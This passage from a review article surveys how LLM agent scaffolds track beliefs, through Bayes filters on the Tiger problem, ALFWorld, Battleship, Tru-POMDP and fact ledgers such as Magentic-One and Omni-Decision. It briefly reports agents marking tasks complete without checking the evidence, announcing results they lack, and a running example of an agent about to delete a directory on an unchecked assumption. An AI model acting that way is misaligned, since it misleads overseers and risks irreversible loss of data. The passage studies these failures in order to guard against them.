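Chattopadhayay and Halder write in their abstract that this combination inherits the optimality guarantees of classical POMDP theory. Their theorem shows only that the agent's actions depend on nothing but its belief. A model that always opened the left-hand door would also satisfy the theorem. They acknowledge later that the theorem does not make the model's choices optimal, so only experiments can show whether a model chooses well from a good belief.

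### Tests on the Tiger problem and a small network

Chattopadhayay and Halder compared three agents, all running GPT-4o, on the same 40 episodes of the Tiger problem. Each episode began with one reading of where the tiger was. One agent saw only the latest reading, another wrote its own belief in prose and updated it, and the third received the exact belief from the engine. The returns in the table count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

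| | Latest reading only | Belief in prose | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the right door | 32 of 40 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Average times it listened before opening | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Average return | −12.0 | −12.0 | 3.1 |
| 95% interval for the return | −25.8 to 1.8 | −25.8 to 1.8 | −4.4 to 8.2 |

The two agents without the engine opened a door straight after the first reading in every episode, which loses on average when the chance of being right is 85 percent. When given the number 0.8500, GPT-4o usually listened again.

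Part of the gap may arise because none of the prompts printed in the paper includes the accuracy of the hearing, which is only 85 percent. The filter uses that figure to calculate the belief given to the engine's agent, while the other two agents had to remember or guess it. An agent that takes the sound as certain would sensibly open the other door at once. Telling all three agents the accuracy would show more clearly what the exact belief adds.

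The test also provides little evidence about keeping a belief in prose over many steps, because the agent that kept its belief in prose wrote one belief per episode and then opened a door. The evaluation scored all of that agent's beliefs as exactly 50/50, which is also the score it gives when it can't find a probability in the text.

The engine's results varied between runs. In a second batch of 25 episodes with the same prompt and settings, its agent opened the right door 84 percent of the time. Chattopadhayay and Halder also ran 25 episodes without the filter's prediction step, which has no effect when an episode ends as soon as a door opens, and the agent succeeded in 92 percent of them. An agent that always took the action with the highest expected reward for its belief would open a door only at 0.97 and be right 97 percent of the time. The lower figures suggest that GPT-4o sometimes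 opened at 0.85 even though it had the correct probability. When the researchers switched off the filter's correction step, the belief stayed at 0.5, and the model kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes.

The second task was a simulated attack on a network of six machines. Each machine was either vulnerable or secure, which gave 64 possible states. A scan flagged a vulnerable machine 85 percent of the time and a secure one 10 percent of the time. Each scan subtracted 0.5 from the score, a successful attack added 20, and a failed attack subtracted 5. In this task, the engine's prompt included the probability that each machine was vulnerable.

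The average returns were −2.8 for the agent with the engine, −5.4 for the agent with only the latest reading, and 7.9 for the agent that wrote its belief in prose. The 95 percent intervals overlap so heavily that the differences may be due to chance. A second batch with the engine averaged 6.1, which differs from the first batch by 8.9 points, about two-thirds of the largest gap between the agents. The agent with the engine broke into 2.53 machines on average, compared with 2.45 for the agent that wrote its belief in prose and 1.95 for the agent with only the latest reading.

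A flaw in the simulated network may have held all three agents back. According to its tables, only scans provide information, so a failed attack leaves the engine's belief unchanged, even though the failure is evidence that the machine is secure. An agent with no transcript then sees the same probability as before and may well attack again. Only 14 percent of the attacks by the engine's agent succeeded, although half the machines were vulnerable on average. Lidayan and colleagues saw a related problem: agents that worked from written beliefs sometimes repeated uninformative actions because nothing in the belief had changed. If the belief replaces the transcript, it has to include everything the agent would have learned from the transcript.

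The evaluation was much smaller than the abstract implies. In the abstract, Chattopadhayay and Halder describe six rival methods, ten variations of the engine and a replication on an open model. Their results section says they could not afford the full plan and reports three of the six methods, but that count includes the engine itself. They ran three of the ten variations and did not run the replication. They also write that the engine's interval for the Tiger return excludes zero, but their table contradicts this. They ran these tests in September 2026 with GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. Current reasoning models may need less help with a problem this small.

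### Asking where the mug is

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the model keep its transcript and gives it a belief that it can consult. A world model predicts what would happen after a given action. An agent usually proposes an action and reads the prediction, which may not show what is currently uncertain. In one of the paper's examples, a driver wants to change lanes without having checked the blind spot. The predicted lane change may go well only because the prediction happened to have the blind spot empty, so it would be more useful to learn that the blind spot is unchecked.

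Kumar and colleagues therefore built world models that also estimate the present state of the world. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, an agent has to find objects hidden in drawers, cabinets and appliances. Their program first divides the probability equally among the places where the game's rules allow the object to be. When the agent searches a place and doesn't find the object, the program sets that place's probability to zero and renormalises the others, dividing them by their total so that they add up to one again. When the agent finds the object, the program sets the probability of that place to one.

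Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in any of five cabinets:

| Cabinets searched without success | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is the Bayes filter in a simple case. The chance of seeing no mug in cabinet A is 0 if the mug is there and 1 if it is elsewhere. After searching A and B, the agent can ask "where is mug" without using up a move, and the program lists the other three cabinets with probability 0.33 each. An agent that never searches the same cabinet twice needs three searches on average, while one that picks at random from all five cabinets each time needs five.

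The zeros are justified only if a search always finds the mug when it is there. If the agent overlooks a mug one time in five, perhaps because plates hide it, a failed search of A lowers its probability from 0.20 to $0.04 / 0.84 \approx 0.05$. Checking a company's job scheduler is more like this imperfect search, since it can miss a job.

### Memory alone and memory with a belief

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea in three environments. Besides ALFWorld, they used ScienceWorld, where an agent carries out elementary-science experiments in a house with ten rooms, and BabyAI, where it finds coloured objects in a small room it can only partly see. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with two styles of prompt. Each agent worked without help, with questions about the belief, with a checker that blocks impossible actions, or with both.

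Combining the belief with the checker improved on the unaided agent in every case. For Llama on ALFWorld with ReAct, a common prompt style that alternates reasoning and actions, the success rate was 29.9 percent unaided, 43.3 percent with the belief, 43.8 percent with the checker and 62.9 percent with both. The belief shortens searches, and the checker avoids wasting moves that the game would reject. On its own, the checker did not help Qwen on ScienceWorld with the second style of prompt, but adding it to the belief did better than the belief alone.

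Sonnet already solved most of the easier benchmarks, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, without help, and the belief only made it slightly faster. BabyAI was harder for it, and there the belief helped substantially, while the checker did little because Sonnet rarely tried impossible moves. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a strong model can keep track of an easy environment by itself, but they ran Sonnet only once in each setting.

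Kumar and colleagues tested whether memory alone could explain these gains. Their memory-only version kept the same record of searched places, observed objects and the agent's position, and answered the same questions about them. For an object the agent had not found, however, it reported only that the agent had not observed it yet. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, with Llama and Qwen, memory alone helped in some settings, but memory with the belief consistently did better.

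The belief included the game's rules about where objects can be, which the memory did not. In one ALFWorld task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that was in the garbage can. With only the checker, the agent spent its 30 moves on the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove burners, several of which can never contain an egg in this game. With the belief, the agent asked where the egg was and received a list of seven places, including the garbage can, each with probability 0.14. After five failed searches it asked again, and the list contained only the garbage can and the sink. It finished the task in 20 moves.

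Much of the help in this case came from the list of permitted places, which the agent could not have worked out from its observations. In a ScienceWorld task, the program answered a question about a flower pot with "greenhouse", at a probability of 1.00. The comparison with memory therefore shows the combined value of recording uncertainty and having a correct list of possibilities. A memory-only agent that also had the game's rules would be a closer test of the value of recording uncertainty.

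Kumar and colleagues also tested whether giving agents the probabilities helped more than giving them only the list of places. They changed ALFWorld so that objects were much more likely to be in some permitted places than in others, and gave the program the true distribution. Some agents received the places with their probabilities, and others the same places in random order without numbers. Both groups did about equally well by the end of their moves, but the agents with probabilities solved tasks sooner.

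The experiment weighted the place ranked $k$ in proportion to $1/k^{1.25}$, which gives the five cabinets weights of 0.50, 0.21, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.07. An agent that searches them in this order finds the mug after 2.0 searches on average, compared with 3.0 in a random order. Both agents find it if they have time to search all five. Probabilities matter more when a search takes a lot of time or effort, or when the agent can make only a few.

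### What the belief contributed in Battleship

In the experiments so far, a language model chose every action. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, asked how far a program can get when it both tracks the belief and chooses the actions. They used a version of Battleship on an 8-by-8 board with 14 ship cells. The player has 40 shots and can ask up to 15 questions about the ships, with 10 percent noise in the results. They ran 54 games, three on each of 18 boards.

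There are too many ways to place the ships for a program to list them all. Jung and Son's program kept 500 complete layouts, which statisticians call particles, and used random sampling so that each layout appeared in proportion to how well it fit the evidence. If 300 of the 500 layouts have a ship in a cell, the program's belief that the cell contains a ship is 0.6.

The simplest version always fired at the most probable cell and asked no questions, and it won 50.0 percent of its games. The next version scored each possible shot or question by how much it was likely to narrow the belief, and it saved some questions for late in the game. It won 74.1 percent. Neither version used a language model. Jung and Son did not play a version without a belief, so the 50 percent is not a measure of how much belief tracking helped. The nearest comparison uses F1, a measure of shooting accuracy on which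 1 is perfect. The belief-only program scored 0.522, and random shooting had scored 0.317 in earlier work on a similar set of boards.

Planning added 24.1 points, the largest gain in the study. A program that only fires at the most likely cell does badly when many cells are about equally likely, because it never uses a turn to gather information. However, the planning version asked 11.9 questions per game and the simpler one asked none, so the gain includes the value of the answers. Jung and Son reply that the planner chose and timed each question, but they did not test a player that asked as many questions at random. The 95 percent intervals in their table, 37.1 to 62.9 and 61.1 to 83.9, overlap slightly, although they write that the intervals do not. A gap of 13 games in 54 is still fairly strong evidence of a difference between the two versions.

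They also had language models play without a program to track the belief:

| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3n (about 4 billion parameters) | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout (109 billion parameters) | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% |
| Program with a belief only | 50.0% |
| Program with a belief and planning | 74.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.8% |

Gemma and Llama answered without extended reasoning and never won. GPT-5 mini, a mid-sized reasoning model, did about as well as the planning program but had to be called on every turn. So for a capable reasoning model, calculating the belief outside the model may mostly reduce cost and provide a record that people can audit. The comparison included no frontier models from late 2026, which would probably do better than GPT-5 mini.

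Two more layers made the program worse. One let it revise its strategy by fixed rules when its predictions had been going wrong, and it won 55.6 percent of games. The other let a small language model write the revisions, and the program won 53.7 percent, with the language model used on only 4.3 percent of turns. These layers also changed the rules for asking questions, so the drop does not show that revising was harmful. As Jung and Son acknowledge, Battleship suits this approach unusually well, because its hidden state has a precise form and its rules determine which layouts are possible.

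### Someone has to supply the possibilities

In each of these experiments, the researchers knew the possible hidden states in advance. Chattopadhayay and Halder specified the two doors, the 64 network states and the error rates of the readings. Kumar and colleagues took the permitted places from the games' rules and describe their world models as hand-made for each benchmark. They wanted to find out whether an accurate belief helps an agent, and they leave open how a program could learn one in an open-ended environment.

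A wrong list can do more damage than a wrong probability, because the filter never gives any weight to a state that is missing from it. In the case of the nearly full disk, a designer might allow for two possibilities: nothing reads `exports_old`, with probability 0.7, or a scheduled job reads it, with probability 0.3. Suppose a search of the scheduler would miss such a job one time in five, and it finds nothing. The belief that nothing reads the files rises to

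$$\frac{0.7 \times 1}{0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.92$$

Suppose the designer had also thought of an auditor who opens the files by hand every quarter, and had given the three possibilities prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The scheduler search can't reveal the auditor, so the same result gives 0.79 for "nothing reads the files", 0.08 for the job and 0.13 for the auditor. Both calculations are correct. The belief of 0.92 is higher only because the designer listed fewer possibilities, and the agent can't tell this from the number.

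Chattopadhayay and Halder discuss ways around the problem. If the designer knows the form of the tables but not the exact probabilities, the filter can treat the probabilities as hidden facts and revise them along with the state. This makes the calculation much larger. A program could also learn the tables from past interactions, but then the belief is only as accurate as the learned tables. If the tables are wrong, none of the guarantees hold. The filter's alarm for impossible observations catches only gross errors, and the scheduler search above would never trigger it.

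### Having a language model propose the possibilities

Language models contain a good deal of information about where things usually are and what people usually want, so some researchers use them to write the list. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated household robot. The robot receives a vague instruction, such as "prepare the kitchen for a party", and has to work out which objects the person wants, where they should go and which closed cabinet or drawer they are in.

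The scaffold first asks GPT-4.1 for several sets of objects that might satisfy the request, each with a confidence score. For each set, the model then names a destination for every object. Finally, for each object the robot can't see, the model proposes several possible locations, again with scores. Each path through these answers forms one complete hypothesis about the world, and the program multiplies the scores along the path to get the hypothesis's weight. If the model gives 0.7 to a set that includes a wine glass and 0.6 to the dishware cabinet as the glass's location, the hypothesis has a weight of 0.42 before the program scales all the weights to add up to one.

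From then on, code updates the belief. After each action, the program simulates the action in every hypothesis and discards the ones that do not match what the robot then sees. If the surviving hypotheses have less than 30 percent of the weight, the program gives the model the full history and asks for new ones. For example, survivors with 25 percent of the weight keep it, and the new hypotheses share the other 75 percent. A strict Bayes filter would scale the survivors up to 100 percent and rule out everything else. The program instead treats the failure of most hypotheses as a sign that the list was incomplete, so the agent can recover from an omission that the filter alone could not correct.

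The scaffold chooses actions by searching through possible sequences of actions and observations. To estimate how each sequence would end, it uses a simple C++ strategy that another language model, OpenAI's o1, wrote once in advance.

Tang and colleagues tested the robot on 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens, with up to 29 closed places per kitchen. GPT-4.1 agents with no explicit belief succeeded in under 20 percent of the tasks that required three or more unknown objects. With a fuller description of the domain in their prompts, they reached about 40 percent. *Tru-POMDP* did better than all of them and used the fewest tokens. An older method tracked a belief over a fixed list of objects and called the language model repeatedly during its search. It exceeded the ten-minute limit on every task.

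Tang and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. Keeping only the most likely hypothesis reduced performance substantially, because the robot could not recover when that hypothesis was wrong. This directly compares a belief with a single guess, because the same model proposed both. When they removed the filter and had GPT-4.1 write a new belief at every step, performance fell on the hard tasks and planning took up to three times as long. Asking for all the hypotheses in a single query worked worse than the single guess, so a longer list does not help if the model generates it poorly.

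The worst version gave the belief to GPT-4.1 and let it choose the action. The Belief-State Engine divides the work in the same way, and the tasks may explain why the results differ. In the Tiger problem, a good choice requires comparing three expected rewards, and in ALFWorld an agent can go to the first place on a ranked list. Tang and colleagues' robot had to plan the order in which to visit several places, with a penalty for distance travelled. Jung and Son's result is consistent with this, since their largest gain came from the program that chose actions. Some systems split the choice between code and model. *Align While Search* describes an agent that keeps a structured belief outside the model, has a lightweight language model estimate how much each action would reduce the uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

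The kitchen tests favoured the model's guesses. GPT-4o generated the tasks and put the hidden objects in places it judged plausible, and GPT-4.1, a later model from the same company, guessed where they were. Such guesses can be wrong when an environment does not follow common sense, as with the egg in ALFWorld's garbage can. The robot's observations were also free of errors, its actions always worked, and it learned which of its attempted arrangements were wrong.

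A coding agent could use the same method to list who might be reading `exports_old`, and it might well think of the auditor. It would still have to estimate how likely that reader is at this particular company, and common sense is little help with that.

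## What a written ledger of facts records

An agent can describe a company's server in a written ledger without the list of possible states that a Bayes filter needs. It records each statement as a sentence, so twenty yes-or-no facts about the server take twenty lines. An entry can also be a question with no proposed answers, such as whether a backup exists, or an open alternative, such as "the backup is on server 1 or server 2".

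In return, the agent gives up a filter's probability calculations. When an observation rules out cabinet A as the mug's location, a filter raises the probability of every other cabinet by the right amount. A ledger is only text, so a model or a program has to go through the entries after each observation and decide which ones it affects. A ledger also has no probabilities to multiply by rewards, so it can't be used to calculate whether listening once more in the Tiger problem is worth the penalty.

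### Fields and write permissions

An entry can have five fields:

- The *statement* is a single claim or question. "`exports_old` is old and unused" makes a poor entry, because the directory listing supports the first half and not the second.
- The *status* marks the statement as verified, assumed or unknown.
- The *source* points to the observation behind the statement, such as the output of the agent's fourth tool call.
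- The *time observed* matters because the directory may change after the agent has listed it.
- The *dependencies* are the other entries that this one relies on. A program can follow these links in reverse to find everything that a false entry would undermine.

The scaffold also needs a rule about who may write to the ledger. The acting model can write its own entries, a second model call can review them first, or ordinary code can make them according to fixed rules. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger of tasks in mathematical research, where each entry has an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. Only a coordinating agent can write to it, and only when conditions fixed in advance hold, so that the agents doing the work cannot use vague language to fabricate progress. This rule is easier to enforce for tasks than for facts, because a program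 can check that every open task has an owner but generally cannot check that a sentence about the world is true.

In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that one component suggest a change to the stored beliefs and a separate check limit or reject it if the evidence is weak. An auditor should be able to see what changed, which evidence supported the change, and whether the source was reliable.

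### The fact sheet in Magentic-One

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft, describes an early and influential ledger of facts. In its team of five agents, an Orchestrator plans and instructs the other four, which operate a web browser, read files, write code and run it. Before planning a task, the Orchestrator fills in a fact sheet with four headings: given or verified facts, facts to look up, facts to derive, and educated guesses.

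One question in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, is which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The presidents' birthplaces are facts to look up, and the westernmost and easternmost of them are facts to derive. The model may remember that one president was born in Honolulu, and that belongs under educated guesses, where the model can use what it has memorized without presenting it as established. Other agents might rely on a guess only when they get stuck or run out of time.

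The Orchestrator then writes a plan and enters a loop. In each round it answers five questions: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do. A counter goes up whenever the team repeats itself or stops making progress. Once the counter exceeds two, the Orchestrator leaves the loop, considers what went wrong and what it has learned, and rewrites the fact sheet and the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start again.

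The Orchestrator doesn't rewrite the sheet while the team is making steady progress, so a birthplace that an agent has already found can stay under "facts to look up". If the Orchestrator moves a guess to the verified heading during a rewrite, the mistake carries into the next attempt, and the agents no longer have the conversation in which they might have noticed it.

Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent should act next, and performance on GAIA's validation questions fell by 31 percent. The simpler version lacked the fact sheet, but also the plan, the progress checks, the loop detection and the instructions to the other agents, so the test can't show how much the fact sheet contributed. Removing a single worker agent reduced performance by 21 to 39 percent.

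The scores are now out of date. In 2024, the stronger version, which combined GPT-4o with o1-preview, answered 38 percent of GAIA's test questions, while people scored 92 percent. The error analysis remains more relevant. GPT-4o sorted the logs into types of failure, and the second most common was that the team marked a task complete without checking the data behind it. The sheet separated guesses from facts at the start, but the scaffold didn't require the agents to verify their guesses before answering.

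Microsoft has kept the design. Magentic-One ran on a library called AutoGen. The blog joshuaberkowitz.us quotes Microsoft's documentation as calling Agent Framework "the next generation" of AutoGen and another library, Semantic Kernel. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced in July that the pattern, now called Magentic orchestration, was stable in Python and .NET. According to Microsoft's documentation, the standard manager uses fixed prompts from the original paper, and the pattern's performance outside the original design is "untested".

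The four headings are also still in use. A developer's log in Japanese from May 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework の Magentic を試してみた ( C# ver 1.5.0 での確認 )*, prints the sheet that the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote for a user planning an afternoon near Tokyo Station. The model listed the current date and the weather as facts to look up. Among its guesses, it wrote that temperatures would range from 18 to 23 degrees if the request was made in mid-October, though the date was May 9. Because the sheet listed this as a guess, the rest of the team had no reason to treat it as a forecast.

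The first heading, "given or verified", is less precise, because the model also uses it for facts the prompt asks it to list from the request itself. In the example of the nearly full disk, if the user had written that the old exports were safe to delete, the sheet would list that opinion among the verified facts. A source field would let the scaffold distinguish what the user said from what a tool returned.

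People can now review the plan before the agents carry it out. The review request contains the proposed plan and, after a stall, the answers to the five progress questions. The fact sheet arrives in a separate event, so if a developer shows the user only the review request, the user is asked to approve the plan without seeing the guesses behind it.

### Omni-Decision's four fields

In Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Decision*, the ledger also determines when the agent may answer. Their agent answers questions that combine video, audio, web pages and calculation. Its ledger has four fields:

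| Field | What it contains | What the scaffold does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Open evidence needs | Questions the agent must still answer, such as the date of a scene | Chooses the next search |
| Fact slots | Values that the question calls for, such as a number of days | Shows which facts and calculations are missing |
| Confirmed evidence | Observations with their source and their time in the video | Supports the final answer |
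| Unresolved conflicts | Observations that contradict each other, with both sources | Blocks the answer |

At each step, one model call, the planner, reads the ledger and chooses a tool. Another call, the critic, reads the tool's raw output and judges whether it supports, contradicts or omits what the agent needs. A piece of ordinary code, the reducer, then updates the fields, and nothing else can write to them. The planner sees each raw output once and afterwards has only the ledger. It marks some needs as blocking and others as supplementary, and the agent is ready to answer when

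$$\text{ready}(S_t) = (U_t^b = \varnothing) \wedge \text{complete}(F_t) \wedge (C_t = \varnothing)$$

Here $S_t$ is the ledger at step $t$, $U_t^b$ the set of open blocking needs, $F_t$ the fact slots, and $C_t$ the unresolved conflicts. In words, no blocking need is open, every slot has a verified value, and no conflict remains.

One published run is about an 18-minute travel video. The agent has to work out how many days separate a scene in Fiji from a scene in Los Angeles, how many full weeks that makes, and whether a leap day changes the answer. The ledger starts with five open needs and no evidence.

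1. The agent finds the likely passages in the video. The critic's verdict is "insufficient", and all five needs stay open.
2. The agent inspects the first passage, where a title card reads "Fiji Islands, South Pacific, Oct 26th". The reducer stores the card as evidence with its time in the video, and the first need closes.
3. A second card reads "Los Angeles, January 15th". The second need closes.
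4. The agent counts 81 days from October 26 to the following January 15, which is 11 weeks and 4 days, with no February 29 in between. The last three needs close.
5. The answer passes a final check and matches the reference answer.

Neither card shows a year. The question indicates that the story moves forward in time, so January comes after October, but it could be January of a later year, which would make the gap at least 446 days. The agent assumed the nearest January, which was sensible and correct, but the ledger lists "81 days" as a verified value, and none of its four fields is for assumptions.

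Ma and colleagues compared three versions of the agent on the 360 questions of a benchmark called OmniGAIA:

| What the planner reads | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The ledger | 81.4% |
| A running summary in prose | 68.3% |
| The full history of raw observations | 60.3% |

The version with the summary is the more informative comparison because it kept the critic and the stopping rules, and its summary could be no longer than the ledger at the same step. Its 13-point gap therefore comes largely from the form of the record. The version with the full history also lost the readiness test and the check on its final answer, so its 21-point gap reflects several changes at once.

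The ledger did not make up for a weak planner. The same scaffold scored 14.7 percent when Qwen3-Omni-30B replaced GPT-5.2 in the planner and the critic. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the agent used to interpret video and sound, scored 79.4 percent when it answered the questions directly, not far behind the full agent with GPT-5.2. Gemini's figure may be too high, because its own search appears to have reached the website that hosts the benchmark's data, which Ma and colleagues had blocked for their agent. Their agent made about 30 model calls per question and processed about eight times as much prompt text as Gemini alone, but it cost $1.20 per question, compared with $2.80 for Gemini. Most of the agent's calls handled only text, which is cheaper than video.

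The ledger also makes failures easier to locate. In one failed run, it showed that the agent never read a station's name in a photograph, and the rest of the question depended on that name. On average, correct runs closed 66 percent of the needs they had listed, and failed runs closed 33 percent. Correct runs left some needs open partly because a supplementary need may stay open once the answer no longer depends on it.

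### Assumptions as entries in Solver Agent

Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026), in *Solver Agent*, use a ledger for long calculations in theoretical physics, where a hidden choice of convention can change a result. Before deriving anything, the main model has to record its interpretation of the problem, the definitions and conventions it will use, and where the results should hold. Each becomes an "assumption" entry. Other entry types include derivations, computations, results, verifications and corrections.

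An entry's type is separate from its status, which can be accepted, rejected or superseded, so an assumption is still an assumption after it is accepted. In the travel video, "the Los Angeles scene falls in the January after the Fiji scene" would be an accepted assumption, and the entry for the figure of 81 days would cite it along with the two title cards.

Each result in the ledger must cite the computation it interprets, and the final answer must cite the entries that support it. Anyone who doubts the answer can follow these citations back through results and computations to the assumptions. When a verifier, a separate model call, rejects a step, the step stays in the ledger with the verdict beside it. The main model must add a correction and redo whatever depended on the rejected step.

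The verifier that checks a single step receives only the entry under review and the entries it cites. It can't fill a gap from the surrounding conversation, as the main model could, so a missing premise is easier to notice. A second verifier works backward from the final answer through the whole ledger before the researcher sees it, and any later change to the solution requires a new review.

Morgensztern and colleagues write that the system has been less likely than ordinary chat interfaces to announce results it does not have, but they give no figures for this. They also acknowledge that an accepted verdict is not a proof, and that a verifier can examine an assumption only once somebody has written it down.

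### The export directory as a ledger

For the agent with the nearly full disk, a ledger with all five fields might look like this at 10:05, just before the deletion:

| No. | Statement | Status | Source | Time | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `exports_old` holds 1,140 files, 212 GB | Verified | Listing, step 4 | 10:02 | |
| 2 | The newest file is eleven months old | Verified | Listing, step 4 | 10:02 | |
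| 3 | Nothing still reads the files | Assumed | The directory's name | | |
| 4 | Does a backup exist? | Unknown | | | |
| 5 | `exports_old` is on the disk that is full | Assumed | None | | |
| 6 | Deleting `exports_old` will free 212 GB on that disk | Assumed | Inference | | 1, 5 |
| 7 | Plan: delete `exports_old` | Held | | | 3, 4, 6 |

The scaffold can treat each status differently. The agent can rely on a verified entry without repeating the check, so it doesn't need to list the directory again to tell the user its size. An unknown entry becomes a task, as an open need does in Omni-Decision, and the agent looks for a tool it could use to find the answer. An assumption may guide planning, but the scaffold pauses any consequential action that relies on it.

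When the agent requests the deletion, a short program follows the links from entry 7. It finds an assumption about readers, an unanswered question about the backup and, through entry 6, an assumption about the disk (entry 5). The scaffold returns these to the agent instead of running the command. Entry 5 is the quickest to settle, because the Unix command `df` shows which disk holds a given directory. If it is the right disk, entry 5 becomes verified.

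The agent then searches the server's job scheduler and finds no job that mentions the directory. It adds an eighth entry to the ledger and marks it verified: "at 10:09, a search of this server's scheduler found no job that names `exports_old`". Entry 3 stays assumed, because a job on another server or an auditor could still read the files.

Somebody has to supply the links between entries as well as the statements, and the table is missing the link from entry 6 to entry 3. On Unix systems, a deleted file takes up disk space for as long as a program has it open, so entry 6 also depends on entry 3. A program that follows only the recorded links would mark the 212 GB as settled too early.

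### Who decides that a fact is verified

The scaffold stopped the deletion only because the model had labelled its guess as a guess. If the model had marked entry 3 as verified and given the listing at step 4 as its source, a program that checks whether the source exists would have accepted the entry.

The designs above reduce this problem to different degrees. In Magentic-One, the Orchestrator makes the guesses and decides which heading they go under. Omni-Decision's reducer controls all writing, but it acts on the verdict of a critic that is the same model as the planner, run in a separate call. Ma and colleagues argue that a separate call helps because language models do not reliably correct their own errors without outside feedback, but neither of their comparisons removes only the critic, so its contribution is unknown. In Solver Agent, the verifiers can run on a different model from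 the main solver and have their own tools for repeating a calculation.

Omni-Decision's critic missed some of the agent's errors. Of the agent's 67 wrong answers, Ma and colleagues traced nine to verification, where it overlooked a conflict or accepted evidence that did not settle the question. Another 27 began earlier, when the video or image tools failed to deliver the evidence. The critic reads only text, so it cannot look at the video or images itself.

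In another run, two subtitles disagreed about which actor played a character in the Harry Potter films. The ledger recorded the conflict, and code blocked the answer, as it should, until the model decided the conflict was over. After two more checks, the critic accepted Kenneth Branagh, and the trace lists records of his birth date as the support. The choice was correct, but a birth date does not show which part an actor played.

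A wrong label can also lead to further errors. The position paper by Li and colleagues describes how an early error, once stored as an assumption, can later be mistaken for confirmation. Suppose a second agent reads entry 3 and notes that the exports are unused. If the first agent later finds that note, the ledger has two entries that agree, but both rest on the directory's name. Their links would reveal the common origin if the second agent recorded where its information came from.

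The strictest remedy is to let only code mark an entry as verified. The developer who tested Magentic orchestration built a small version of this in a follow-up, *Microsoft Agent Framework の Magentic を頑張って動かしてみた ( C# ver 1.5.0 での確認 )*. The three tools, which looked up the time, the weather and local sights, stored their outputs as they ran. A function then gave the manager those outputs as confirmed facts, listed any still missing, and told it not to declare the request satisfied until it had them all. The model could not add a guess to this list. In three trial runs, each tool ran exactly once, and two runs reached a final answer. The developer also made four other changes, so the trial shows that the method is feasible, but not how much it helps.

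It also shows that "verified" can mean only that code confirmed what a tool returned, not that the returned text was true or answered the user's question. The weather tool was a stand-in that returned the same forecast for Tokyo on any day. For a request about the area around Tokyo Station, the sights tool returned mostly places elsewhere in the city, such as Ueno and Asakusa, and the final suggestions followed its results.

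Code-only promotion also takes work, because a developer has to write a rule for every kind of statement that code may verify. That is manageable for three tools but not for an agent that can run any shell command. Many of the most important statements have no such rule. For example, no command returns "nothing reads these files", so under a strict policy entry 3 could never become verified, and the scaffold would hold the deletion until someone stepped in or loosened the rule.

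Solver Agent's division between computations and results suggests a compromise in which code stores a tool's output word for word and the model writes its interpretation as a separate entry that cites the output. In the export directory's ledger, code would write the entry about the scheduler search, and entry 3 would cite it. Entry 3 would still be an assumption, but a search would now support it instead of a directory's name. Its label would stay the same because the ledger has only three statuses.

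## Marking how certain each entry is

The ledger for `exports_old` marks "nothing still reads the files" as "assumed" both before and after the agent searches the job scheduler. A word such as "possible" or "probable" beside the entry would record the difference in certainty.

### Putting odds into words

Such words have also caused trouble for intelligence analysts. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalls a US intelligence estimate of March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A State Department official took the phrase to mean fairly low odds, but Kent, who had helped to write the estimate, had meant about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

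Kent and a colleague drew up a list of 11 phrases with odds attached, but decided that it made finer distinctions than their evidence could support. They cut it to five:

| Phrase | Chance that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
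| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent kept "possible" off this scale. He wanted analysts to use it only for important events that were neither certain nor impossible, and for which they had no evidence to justify any odds. "Unknown" serves much the same purpose in a ledger.

Language models read most of these phrases roughly as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 phrases into numbers from 0 to 100. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people had in 20 earlier studies, but usually gave somewhat higher numbers. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. A person reviewing an agent's ledger may therefore read "possible" as a weaker claim than the model intended.

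The models rated each phrase by itself, but a label in a ledger is always attached to a statement. Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models give the same phrase a higher number when they treat the attached statement as true, and that this effect is much larger in models than in people.

### The seven labels in Agent-BRACE

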